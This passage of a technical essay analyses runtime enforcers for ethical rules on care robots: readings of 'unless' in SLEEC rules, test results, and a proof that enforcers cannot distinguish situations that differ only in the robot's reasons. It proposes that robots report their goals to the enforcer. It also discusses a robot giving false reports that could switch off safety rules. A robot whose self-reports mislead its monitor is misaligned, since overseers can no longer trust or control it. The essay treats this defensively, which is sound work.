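UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient, IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how to continue,
UNLESS the patient has physical problems from the exercises, IN WHICH CASE suspend the session, tell the patient and alert the nurse.

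This works well for a patient who stops early because he is bored. The robot encourages him, and if he still doesn't continue, it asks what he would like to do.

It works less well for a patient who finishes all her repetitions and then notices that her knee hurts. The condition about physical problems is true, but the one about repetitions is false, so the default applies and the robot shows her the next exercise a minute later. If the pain makes her stop halfway, the robot encourages her to go on. It alerts the nurse only if she has missed repetitions, has already received encouragement and has a physical problem.

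De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot can distinguish low motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts a session. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. That is a fair reason to encourage a patient who is only tired, but it doesn't cover one who has finished her repetitions in pain, because she has none left for the robot to encourage her to complete.

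### Two readings of "unless"

This result follows from how SLEEC@run.time interprets "unless". The interpretation comes from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, who translated the rules into ordinary logic. They take "*P* unless *Q*, in which case *R*" to mean

(¬*Q* → *P*) ∧ (*Q* → *R*)

In words, *P* holds if *Q* is false, and *R* holds if *Q* is true. With two or more exceptions, the meaning also depends on where the brackets go. Troquard and colleagues nest each exception inside the one before it:

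*C*₀ → (*O*₀ unless *C*₁, in which case (*O*₁ unless *C*₂, in which case *O*₂))

Under this nested reading, *C*₂ matters only if *C*₁ is true. A footnote in the same paper mentions that the brackets could also go the other way:

*C*₀ → ((*O*₀ unless *C*₁, in which case *O*₁) unless *C*₂, in which case *O*₂)

Now *C*₂ counts whether or not *C*₁ is true, so the last true exception decides. The SLEEC language from the University of York works like this, as Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) set out in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*. Here is what S2 requires under each reading when the patient is not exercising:

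| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Nested reading (SLEEC@run.time) | Last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert nurse |
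| Yes | Yes | No | Ask patient | Ask patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

The readings disagree in four of the eight cases. When there is only one exception, as in S4, they always agree. With *n* exceptions that all lead to different actions, they agree in only *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ cases, so the share of cases where they disagree grows quickly as people add exceptions.

The difference is easy to overlook because both readings lead to the same action in this literature's standard example. A robot must open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. If the user is dressed and highly distressed, the default applies under the nested reading and the last exception applies under the York reading, but the robot opens the curtains under both.

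A rule for a firefighting drone can lead to different behaviour depending on how its exceptions are interpreted. When its camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. If the temperature is above 35°C and nobody is nearby, the drone has no obligation in the York language. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, but its code would make the drone sound the alarm. The project's web page, GSSI Robotics' *SLEEC@run.time*, states that the last true exception takes precedence, but the code directly below that statement works differently.

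Neither reading suits every rule. At mealtimes, S5 requires the robot to remind a patient who isn't ready to eat, with exceptions for sleep, REM sleep (the stage with most dreaming) and a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the nested reading, the hypoglycaemia exception applies only to patients in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder. The York reading alerts the nurse in both cases, which is surely the rule's purpose.

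The nested reading is better for S6. The robot delivers the planned meal by default. If the patient wants something else, the robot explains the diet and still delivers the planned meal, unless the patient's training results allow different food. Under the York reading, a patient whose training results allow different food would get it even if he was happy with the planned meal.

The disagreement also affects safety checks. Yaman and colleagues describe tools that search a set of rules for conflicts before anyone deploys the robot. A hospital that checked its rules with these tools and then ran them on SLEEC@run.time would be running rules with a different meaning from the ones it checked. Showing the rule writers a table like the one for S2 would be an easy precaution, since a physiotherapist could spot the patient with the sore knee without knowing any logic.

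### From probe to task

SLEEC@run.time is a MAPE-K loop around the robot, split into a monitor, an enforcer and an executor. The rules run as an abstract state machine, a formal model of a program. It consists of a state (a collection of named values) and instructions of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". In each step, the machine simultaneously makes all the changes whose conditions hold.

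Suppose a patient with low glucose asks for a biscuit at three o'clock:

1. The monitor's probe reads data through the robot's own interfaces. It gets the glucose reading from the patient's smartwatch, the request from speech recognition and the time from the clock.
2. The monitor turns these data into the conditions that the rules use: the patient has asked for food, it is not mealtime, and glucose is low.
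3. The enforcer receives the changed conditions and runs one step of the state machine. The machine clears its previous output, evaluates all the rules and marks "give snack" and "inform nurse" as obligations.
4. The executor receives the obligations, along with any delays or deadlines, and translates them into tasks, such as fetching the snack and sending a message.
5. The executor's effector passes the tasks to the robot's behaviour manager, the component that normally plans and starts tasks. The behaviour manager carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

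The robot can switch tasks safely only when it is in a stable state. A robot halfway through handing over a tray, for instance, would have to finish first. De Sanctis and colleagues leave this to the robot's own software, along with motor control and recovery from faults.

SLEEC@run.time adds tasks and relies on the robot to perform them, unlike an enforcer that overrides motor commands. A rule that forbids something, such as sharing medical data without consent, presumably works only if the behaviour manager drops the forbidden task.

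This design has the advantage of keeping the rules separate from the robot's program. For example, the excerpt from the model defines a room as too warm at 26°C, and an administrator could upload a version with a different limit while the robot is running. Before deployment, software can run the model on random inputs and check statements that must always be true, for instance that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time.

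### Three regions of the ethics state space

De Sanctis and colleagues describe what the enforcer is trying to achieve in terms of an ethics state space. This contains only those facts about the robot and its surroundings that matter for people's ethical principles, so it might include whether a patient wants privacy but not which route the robot has planned. They divide it into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered.
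- In the ethics-critical region, at least one condition of a rule holds, and the robot can return to the respectful region by fulfilling its obligations.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back.

When the patient asks for a biscuit, the system enters the critical region. It returns to the respectful region once she has her snack and the nurse knows about it. A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, some set of obligations brings it back to the respectful region.

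The name "critical" is a bit misleading, because in practice it means that a rule currently requires something. For example, a patient sitting at the table ready for lunch triggers S6, which puts the system in the critical region even though nothing is wrong.

The system can end up in the disregarding region because it has no rules, its rules are incomplete, or the robot fails to follow them. The enforcer cannot detect a missing rule. For example, if no rule covers waking a patient after surgery, the robot can wake one without triggering any rule, and the situation looks the same as the respectful region. The definition of the respectful region deals with this by assuming that the set of rules is complete, which is a strong assumption when nine rules have to cover a rehabilitation centre.

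### What the tests measured

Four experts reviewed the rules in individual interviews. According to GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers recruited people who were available and had worked with them before. One expert proposed a rule for patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise. Another suggested splitting the rule for starting a session so that patients could decide about the door themselves.

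The experts also disagreed about why the robot should withhold data when there is no consent. One saw this as a legal requirement, while two saw it as respect for the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the legal view, which changed the principle attached to the rule but not what the robot does.

All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, so the interviews are evidence that the rules make sense to specialists. A nurse or a patient with diabetes might have objected to different things, such as the robot encouraging someone in pain.

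The researchers then ran 750 test cases, each with random values for the conditions and a list of the obligations that should follow. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in every case. The researchers concluded that the enforcer always brings the system back to the ethics-respectful region.

In the 750 test cases, a test program supplied the conditions in place of the robot's perception and stood in for its actuators. The results show that the software executes the rules correctly, but not that a robot can tell whether a patient is in pain, or that patients would be better off if it followed these rules. If the camera counts eight squats as ten, the enforcer will correctly apply the rule to a false condition and show the next exercise.

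The tests can't detect a badly written rule either, because the expected answers come from the same rules. S1, which covers the start of a session, seems to contain such a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. But the last exception requires it to do nothing if it has not yet asked, so as printed, the robot asks only if it has already asked. The condition is presumably reversed, since two other rules cover what happens after the patient answers. If the running model contained the same mistake, the robot would say nothing and still pass the test.

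The enforcer took an average of 76.1 milliseconds, with a range of 63 to 104, to deliver an obligation to the robot after conditions changed. The state machine accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of that, and the program that calls it accounted for more than half. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about eight centimetres during the average delay, which is fine for rules about meals and exercises. But the measurement excludes perception and carrying out the task, either of which could easily take longer.

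The paper calls this a "worst-case" set-up because the test program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. But the enforcer ran on a Dell workstation and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. The Raspberry Pi did the lighter work, so the delay could be longer on a robot that has to run everything itself. Another 250 cases ran entirely on a 2020 laptop, and the paper reports an average of 0.113 milliseconds for them. The unit should probably be seconds, because 0.113 milliseconds is far less than the state machine alone took in the main test.

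To find out how the delay grows, the researchers generated 110 artificial sets of rules, with 10 to 60 rules each and up to 1,200 clauses (defaults or exceptions) in total. The state machine's time grew with roughly the square of the number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so twice as many clauses take about four times as long. The rehabilitation robot has 23 clauses, and the state machine took less than about 300 milliseconds with around 300, so a hospital could add many rules before the delay became a problem.

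The researchers demonstrated S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed exercises and asked on its screen whether the patient wanted to rest, stop or continue. This shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, at least for one rule. The ARI version doesn't yet implement time constraints, which S2 and S5 contain, and the paper reports no trial with patients.

### Building the rules into the robot's tasks

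*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes CO-SLEEC, which puts the rules inside the robot's tasks instead of around the robot. CO-SLEEC uses context-oriented programming, in which a programmer writes several versions of the same function and the software chooses one to suit the current situation.

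In their version of the curtain rule, the programmer writes three variants of one task, "respond to a request to open the curtains". In the default variant, the robot opens them. In the variant for an undressed user, it refuses and explains why, and in the variant for a distressed user, it gives a warning and opens them. A ROS node called the Context Listener tracks the situation, and a manager activates the matching variant in advance, so the robot runs whichever variant is already active when the user asks.

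CO-SLEEC starts the right version of a task, so there is less to interrupt than under SLEEC@run.time, where the robot may have to abandon a task it has planned. The drawback of CO-SLEEC is that it ties the rules more closely to the program. If the ethics committee adds an exception, a programmer has to write another version of the task, whereas SLEEC@run.time needs only a new rule as long as the robot already has the required capability.

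Casadei and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the situation changes during the task, for example if the user begins to undress while the curtains are opening. SLEEC@run.time would at least re-evaluate its rules when the condition changed. The CO-SLEEC paper is a short abstract without an evaluation, so there are no delays or error rates to compare.

### The cost of reasoning with rules

Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The general problem is hard because facts can be unknown and one rule's obligation can be another rule's condition, so the software may have to consider every combination of true and false values.

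A running robot can usually avoid this. If it treats every condition as either true or false, and the obligations are lists of actions, it only has to check whether each rule applies. Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard make this restriction explicit in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*. They keep observations and obligations strictly separate, leave out time limits and translate the rules into Datalog, a simple logic language designed for querying large collections of facts. In their translation, the last true exception determines the outcome, as in the York language.

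They tested it on the curtain rule, extended to many users and rooms. On a laptop, the software took about 12 seconds for a million users and ten million rooms. Longer rules took longer to process. In a second example, a program chooses a charity for a donation, and each additional charity adds an exception to the rule. With 1,000 charities, the software being tested took just under 15 minutes.

No rehabilitation centre has a million patients, so these results mainly show that the amount of data won't be the bottleneck. The omission of time limits matters more because it excludes S2's one-minute rest and S5's deadline for waking a patient.

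Datalog also treats anything that isn't on record as false. In the curtain example, this is cautious: if the sensors have not registered that the user is dressed, the robot refuses to open the curtains. A direct translation of S4 would be riskier, because if the smartwatch lost its connection, the software would have no record of low glucose and the robot would refuse a snack to a patient who might need one. An engineer could prevent this by adding a condition for missing data.

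### Rules that require an explanation

Three of the nine rules require the robot to explain something. Under S3, it must refuse to share medical data without consent or with an unauthorised person, and explain why. S4 requires it to explain why a patient can't eat between meals, and S6 why a patient should keep to the diet. The curtain rule in CO-SLEEC also requires an explanation.

None of these designs includes an explainer that could work out the answer. In SLEEC@run.time, an explanation is a capability that the robot must already have, like greeting a patient or closing a door. The state machine marks the capability as required and can attach a time limit, but its output has no field for the condition that triggered the rule. The enforcer keeps logs, which De Sanctis and colleagues intend for debugging and manual inspection. The overview of the code from GSSI Robotics lists the monitor,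 enforcer, executor and test program, but no component for explanations.

CO-SLEEC leaves the explanation to whoever programs that version of the task. Troquard and colleagues write the explanation into the rule, so the robot tells the user that it can't open the curtains while the user is undressed. That works because the refusal has only one possible reason. In the larger example by Mirani and colleagues, the robot refuses either because the user is undressed or because the user is in a different room from the window. In both cases it says only that the curtains cannot be opened.

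A fixed sentence would be enough for S4, since the only reason for refusing food is that it isn't mealtime. S3 has two possible reasons for a refusal, and the state machine's output is the same for both. If a physiotherapist asks for a patient's training data and the robot won't share them, the executor receives an instruction to explain the refusal, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the patient has withheld consent or the physiotherapist lacks authorisation.

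## What a rule enforcer cannot do without explanations

The refusal to the physiotherapist is easy to improve. The enforcer presumably receives consent and authorisation as separate conditions, so it already has the reason and only needs to pass it on. Explaining is much harder when the reason lies in the robot's own decision-making, because the enforcer never receives it.

### Explaining the rule and explaining the robot

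An enforcer can explain its decision by returning the active clause, which is the default or exception that produced the obligation, along with the conditions that made it apply. For a patient who can't have a biscuit, the conditions would be her request, the time and her normal glucose reading. SLEEC@run.time already evaluates these, so adding them to its output should take little work.

That would supply the explanations that S3 and S4 require, but it would not explain why a patient should keep to his diet, as S6 requires. The active clause contains only the fact that he wants something else, so the medical reason has to come from his doctor or the diet plan.

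The clause can't explain the robot's behaviour either. If S6 requires the robot to deliver lunch and the robot stays in the kitchen, the clause shows only why it should have left. The robot may have stayed because of a blocked door, a low battery or a planner still working on another task. Finding out which requires an explanation facility that has recorded the robot's decisions.

De Sanctis and colleagues, who designed SLEEC@run.time, don't mention this limit. Their shorter paper names only further scenarios and stakeholders as future work, and the longer one discusses planning, time limits and negotiation with users. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, where they call for models that a running system can use to represent partial knowledge and support explanations of its decisions in ethically ambiguous situations.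 But they focus on people's uncertain and changing preferences, and don't discuss an enforcer that lacks the robot's reasons.

### The argument from identical readings

The case for giving an enforcer those reasons rests on three premises:

1. An enforcer's orders depend only on what its probes have reported.
2. For some rules, the right obligation depends on why the robot is acting.
3. Two situations can differ in the robot's reason and still produce the same probe readings.

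If all three are true, every enforcer gives a wrong order in at least one such situation.

Premise 1 describes how enforcers work. De Sanctis and colleagues write their rule conditions as statements about variables that the probe senses. An enforcer may also use the time and earlier readings, but both count as part of what it has received.

Premise 2 is more debatable, because many rules apply whatever the robot's reason for acting. A robot that must stand still near patients has to do so on every errand. Privacy rules, however, often depend on purpose. For example, a hospital might allow the robot to enter an occupied room to deliver something there, but not to use the room as a short cut.

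Premise 3 holds if the enforcer's probes report only the robot's position, its speed and whether the room is occupied, because both visits then produce the same readings until the robot reaches the door.

The proof is short. Let *o*(*w*) be everything the probes have reported in situation *w*, *r*(*w*) the obligation that the rule requires there, and *e* the function that the enforcer uses to turn readings into orders. For the delivery *w*₁ and the short cut *w*₂,

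*o*(*w*₁) = *o*(*w*₂), so *e*(*o*(*w*₁)) = *e*(*o*(*w*₂)).

But *r*(*w*₁) ≠ *r*(*w*₂), so this single order is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the enforcer lets the robot in with probability *p*, it errs with probability 1 − *p* on deliveries and *p* on short cuts, and these error rates always add up to 1. The proof assumes that the obligations exclude each other. If one situation requires the robot to wait and the other requires it to alert a nurse, the enforcer can order both, though some alerts will be unnecessary.

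Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, proved a general version of this result for guards, which are software that checks an AI agent's actions before allowing them. A guard that accepts every acceptable action and no others exists if and only if situations with the same observations always require the same decision. In their example, an agent helps a woman renew her passport. She edits the form before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. The guard must then treat the edited form like the unedited one. Further computation on the same records can't reveal the difference, so the guard needs a service that reports edits.

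Their examples concern software agents, and they don't apply the result to a robot's reasons. The proof still holds in that case, because it doesn't depend on what kind of fact distinguishes the two situations.

A simulation of a care robot shows the effect. Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, had a resident tell the robot not to follow into the bathroom. In one run, the resident came out after 20 minutes. In another, the resident never came out. They compared three ways of deciding whether to go in, and the times below count from the start of the run:

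| How the robot decides | Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Resident never comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Stays out | Stays out |
| Rules it can bend, guided by stored expert opinions | Goes in at 21.5 minutes | Goes in at 21.5 minutes |
| A score for wellbeing, autonomy and the robot's availability | Stays out | Goes in at 135.5 minutes |

The robot with fixed rules abandons a resident who may have collapsed, and the robot that bends its rules intrudes on one who is merely slow. No robot could have chosen correctly in both runs at 21.5 minutes, because the runs were identical until then. The robot with the score acts correctly in both, but only because it waits until the slow resident has left. By then the other resident has been without help for about two hours. The same logic applies when the hidden fact is the robot's reason rather than the resident's condition.

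### The corridor stop again

In the corridor log, the medicine robot stops once because a patient is approaching and once because it has lost its position with a patient nearby. Suppose a rule requires it to drive on after the patient has passed, unless it has lost its position, in which case it must stay and alert a technician. An enforcer that receives only the laser scan, the detected patient and the robot's speed gets the same data both times, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The wrong order would either send a lost robot off from the wrong place on its map or leave a working robot blocking the corridor with the medicine on board.

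Waiting might resolve the uncertainty. If the patient walks away and the robot still doesn't move, something else was probably holding it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, defines when an observer can detect a hidden event *φ*, such as a fault, in this way:

G(*φ* → F K P *φ*)

In words, it is always true (G) that if the fault occurs, the observer eventually (F) knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P). One of Bollig's example systems fails this test because the fault never changes its visible behaviour. Another passes because a visible signal follows every fault, though it may take any length of time to appear.

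A monitor can return an inconclusive verdict ("?") while it waits, but an enforcer has no neutral option because doing nothing lets the robot continue.

### What enforcement theory covers

Enforcement is also limited by what the enforcer can do and what it controls. The theory comes from computer security, where an enforcer watches an untrusted program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) starts from Schneider's 2000 result that enforcers that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For example, such an enforcer can keep a robot out of a room but can't make it deliver medicine.

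Edit automata, introduced by Ligatti and colleagues, can also suppress single actions and insert new ones. If a robot is about to enter a room without announcing itself, an edit automaton can hold back the movement, insert the announcement and then release the movement. This extends enforcement to infinite renewal properties. An endless run that satisfies one of these properties satisfies the rule at infinitely many points along the way. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. On a robot, though, the software can hold back a message or a command, but not a movement that has already begun.

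Basin and colleagues added a distinction between actions an enforcer can prevent and those it can only observe. An enforcer can block the robot's drive command but not a patient's next step. It therefore can't enforce "the robot is never within two metres of a patient", because a patient can walk up to a stationary robot. "The robot never drives within two metres of a patient" is more realistic, though the robot also needs some distance to brake. Alglave and Cousot prove the corresponding condition for their guards, which is that a violation must first appear at a step the system controls, so that the guard has a chance to stop it.

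In the classic version of this theory, a rule is a set of permitted sequences of actions. If a delivery and a short cut consist of the same sequence of actions, no such rule can permit one and forbid the other. So an engineer can't write the hospital's rule about short cuts in this form until the robot's software reports its reasons as events.

### Consequences for the robot's design

Without access to the robot's reasons, rule writers have to use conditions that can be observed from outside. The conditions in the nine rehabilitation rules concern the patient, other people, the room, the time or something the robot has already done, such as encouraging the patient. None concerns the robot's current goal or belief. The rule language would allow such a condition, but the monitor receives only the data that the robot's interfaces provide. The manufacturer's choice of interfaces therefore limits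 which rules a hospital can enforce.

The enforcer may also have to forbid harmless behaviour. If it must never allow a bad action, the most permissive guard that Alglave and Cousot's theorem allows is

*g*(*o*) = 1 if and only if *A*(*w*) is true for every possible situation *w* that produces the observation *o*.

Here *g*(*o*) = 1 means the guard allows the action, and *A*(*w*) means the action is acceptable in situation *w*. At the door, one of the two possible situations is a short cut, so the guard keeps the robot out and patients in occupied rooms get no deliveries. Adding more possible situations to the model can only make the guard stricter. A hospital would probably soon drop the rule and put up with the short cuts.

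The guard also can't always give a reason for refusing. Alglave and Cousot prove that a reported reason must be true in every situation that produces the same observations. So the guard at the door can't truthfully report to the robot's operator that the robot was taking a short cut, only that it couldn't rule out a short cut.

When the robot doesn't do what a rule requires, the enforcer can't find out why. If the robot fails to wake a patient for a meal, S5's fallback is to alert a nurse, whether the robot's speaker is broken or the patient is a heavy sleeper.

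Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, describes a monitor for SLEEC rules with the same gap. It extends FRET, a NASA tool for writing precise requirements, and compares the obligations it infers with the actions it observes:

violation of *O* = *O* is required and nobody has observed *O*

Suppose a resident asks a care robot to open the window, and the monitor reports a violation. The window may be jammed, the robot may have put another task first, or the sensor may have missed that the window is open. A technician would fix the window, the task priorities or the sensor, depending on the cause.

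Without explanations, the rules are also harder to improve. De Sanctis and colleagues expect "symptoms or signals" from the running system to prompt revisions, and Autili and colleagues want robots to revise ethical preferences continuously. Suppose the enforcer's log shows that the robot stood still all 100 times a patient came close. If navigation faults caused 30 of those stops, the give-way rule worked at most 70 times, and the log can't show which times those were. A hospital that relied on the log might relax another safeguard because the rule seemed to work perfectly.

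### Monitors that return explanations

Some monitors already explain their verdicts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how software that detects computer break-ins reasons about time, describes WhyMon, which checks rules about timed events. WhyMon explains each verdict with a proof tree, which links the verdict to the events and the parts of the rule that led to it. A separate, mathematically verified program checks the proof. The survey found no other tool for reasoning about time whose documented output an independent program could check this way.

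An enforcer that returned such a proof would be clearly better than one that returned only an obligation. In the corridor example, the proof might show that the robot broke the rule because it was moving at 10:42:09 with a patient 1.4 metres away. But it would not explain why the robot moved. *SoK* points out that finding the root cause is a separate task that requires a causal model.

The same caution applies to *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), which describes monitors for continuously changing values such as a car's speed. After one violation, an ordinary monitor of this kind can hide later changes, so a driver may not learn whether the car is still going too fast. The new monitors report what causes the rule to be violated or satisfied, and they need little extra time. However, "cause" here means the part of the speed record that breaks the rule, not the reason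 the car accelerated.

*On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (2021) describes monitors that check the messages between a program and its environment and give different verdicts depending on which of the two broke the agreed order. A similar verdict for the window could distinguish a robot that never sent the command from a motor controller that never confirmed it. This would narrow the search for the fault, but somebody would still have to find out why the robot sent no command.

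The agent itself can provide the explanation if its developers build that in. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) presents a program that gives contrastive explanations for agents that must follow policies. This approach suits an agent whose reasoning the developers can access, but an enforcer wrapped around somebody else's robot has no such access.

### A report for the enforcer

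An enforcer needs only a few fields that it can use in conditions, not a well-written explanation. None of the enforcement papers above specifies a report with such fields, so the format below is an untested proposal. In the example, the medicine robot plans to cross room 12 on its way to ward 4.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Enter room 12 | Match the report to the command |
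| Active goal | Deliver a box to ward 4 | Check whether the rule allows this purpose |
| Triggering belief | A bed is blocking the corridor | Compare the belief with other sensors, or ask a nurse to move the bed |
| Rejected options | Wait for the corridor to clear, or take the service lift | Order one of these instead of a stop |
| Confidence | 0.9 that the bed is there | Ask for another check if the value is low |
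| Log reference | The entry for this decision and the world-model revision it used | Check that the decision is in the log and still current |

With the active goal available, the hospital can write its rule in SLEEC form:

IF the robot is about to enter an occupied room, THEN stop at the door and use another route,
UNLESS the active goal is a delivery to that room, IN WHICH CASE announce the delivery and enter.

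If the report is missing, the software should treat the exception as false, so the robot stops at the door. The rule has only one exception, so both readings of "unless" lead to the same result.

If the enforcer knows which options the robot rejected, it can redirect the robot as well as forbid an action. At the door, it could send the robot to the service lift, which the robot has already identified as a possible route. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot does part of this. It passes its possible actions and sensor data to the checking software, which recommends one or more actions for the robot to choose from. The software also stores an intention with each expert opinion, but this is the expert's reason for an action, not the robot's.

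The log reference guards against outdated reports. In the passport example, the earlier check is evidence only about the form before it was edited. Likewise, a report that the robot is delivering to room 12 is out of date if the pharmacy has since cancelled the order. The enforcer should therefore reject a report if anything the report depends on has changed.

A BDI agent can fill in most of these fields from its plan, but it would have to record the rejected options separately. Nobody can yet fill them in reliably for a robot controlled by one learned model, because the text the model writes may not reflect how it chose its action.

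### Objections and replies

Many hospitals may not need explanations for enforcement. A collision hurts a patient just as much whatever the robot's goal was, so rules about speed and distance should ignore the robot's reasons. In the rehabilitation centre, the enforcer can choose the right obligation under all nine rules without knowing those reasons. The argument from identical readings applies to rules about purpose, so it doesn't show that enforcement is useless without explanations. A similar lack of information is a problem when diagnosing failures, giving people truthful explanations and revising rules. A hospital that needs none of these can use outward conditions alone.

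Engineers could also add probes. In the corridor, a probe that reports whether the robot has lost its position would be enough to choose the right action, because a lost robot should stay put whatever stopped it. But the probe wouldn't be enough for a rule that requires the robot to tell the patient why it stopped, since a robot can lose its position and still stop because of the patient.

The same happens at the door of room 12. The pharmacy's order list would settle most cases by showing whether a delivery is due there. But a robot with boxes for both room 12 and ward 4 might cross the room on its way to the ward and deliver room 12's box on its way back. The list can't show which visit is the delivery.

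Alglave and Cousot's theorem shows that a set of probes is enough exactly when it distinguishes every pair of situations that require different decisions. If two such situations differ only in the robot's reason, one of the probes has to report that reason. Adding probes is then the right answer, but it means building part of an explanation facility. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but this is unlikely to matter much with a few dozen candidate probes.

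A more serious worry is that the robot's report may be false. Suppose 90% of the robot's visits to occupied rooms are deliveries. An enforcer that has no reports and always lets the robot in is wrong 10% of the time. If reports name the wrong purpose 5% of the time, an enforcer that follows them is wrong only 5% of the time, but if they are wrong 20% of the time, it would do better to ignore them. A hospital should therefore measure how faithful the reports are before it lets a rule depend on them, for example by changing the reported cause and running the robot again.

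The consequences of a false report matter too. A false report about a delivery might let the robot intrude on a patient, which is bad but tolerable if rare. But a false report should never be able to switch off rules that prevent injuries. For those rules, the enforcer can use a report to add a restriction or to choose between actions that are safe whether or not the report is true, but not to lift a restriction.

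Finally, explanations can be slow. HEXAR took 1.73 seconds on average, compared with 76 milliseconds for SLEEC@run.time. At one metre per second, the robot would travel 1.73 metres before HEXAR finished. But most of HEXAR's delay presumably comes from language models, which the proposed report doesn't need. The robot's software can fill in the report's fields when it makes the decision, before it sends the command.

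Checking structured records can be fast. Alglave and Cousot's software took a median of 4 microseconds to check an action against 8 recorded events and 93 microseconds against 304. These times exclude network delays. Setting up the larger test case took about 125 milliseconds, so a robot would have to prepare its records as it runs.

Some reports will still arrive late, for instance if the explainer has to trace a belief through several modules. At the door of room 12, the robot can stand still for two seconds while the enforcer waits for the report. If someone steps in front of the robot, the enforcer should brake at once and process the report afterwards.
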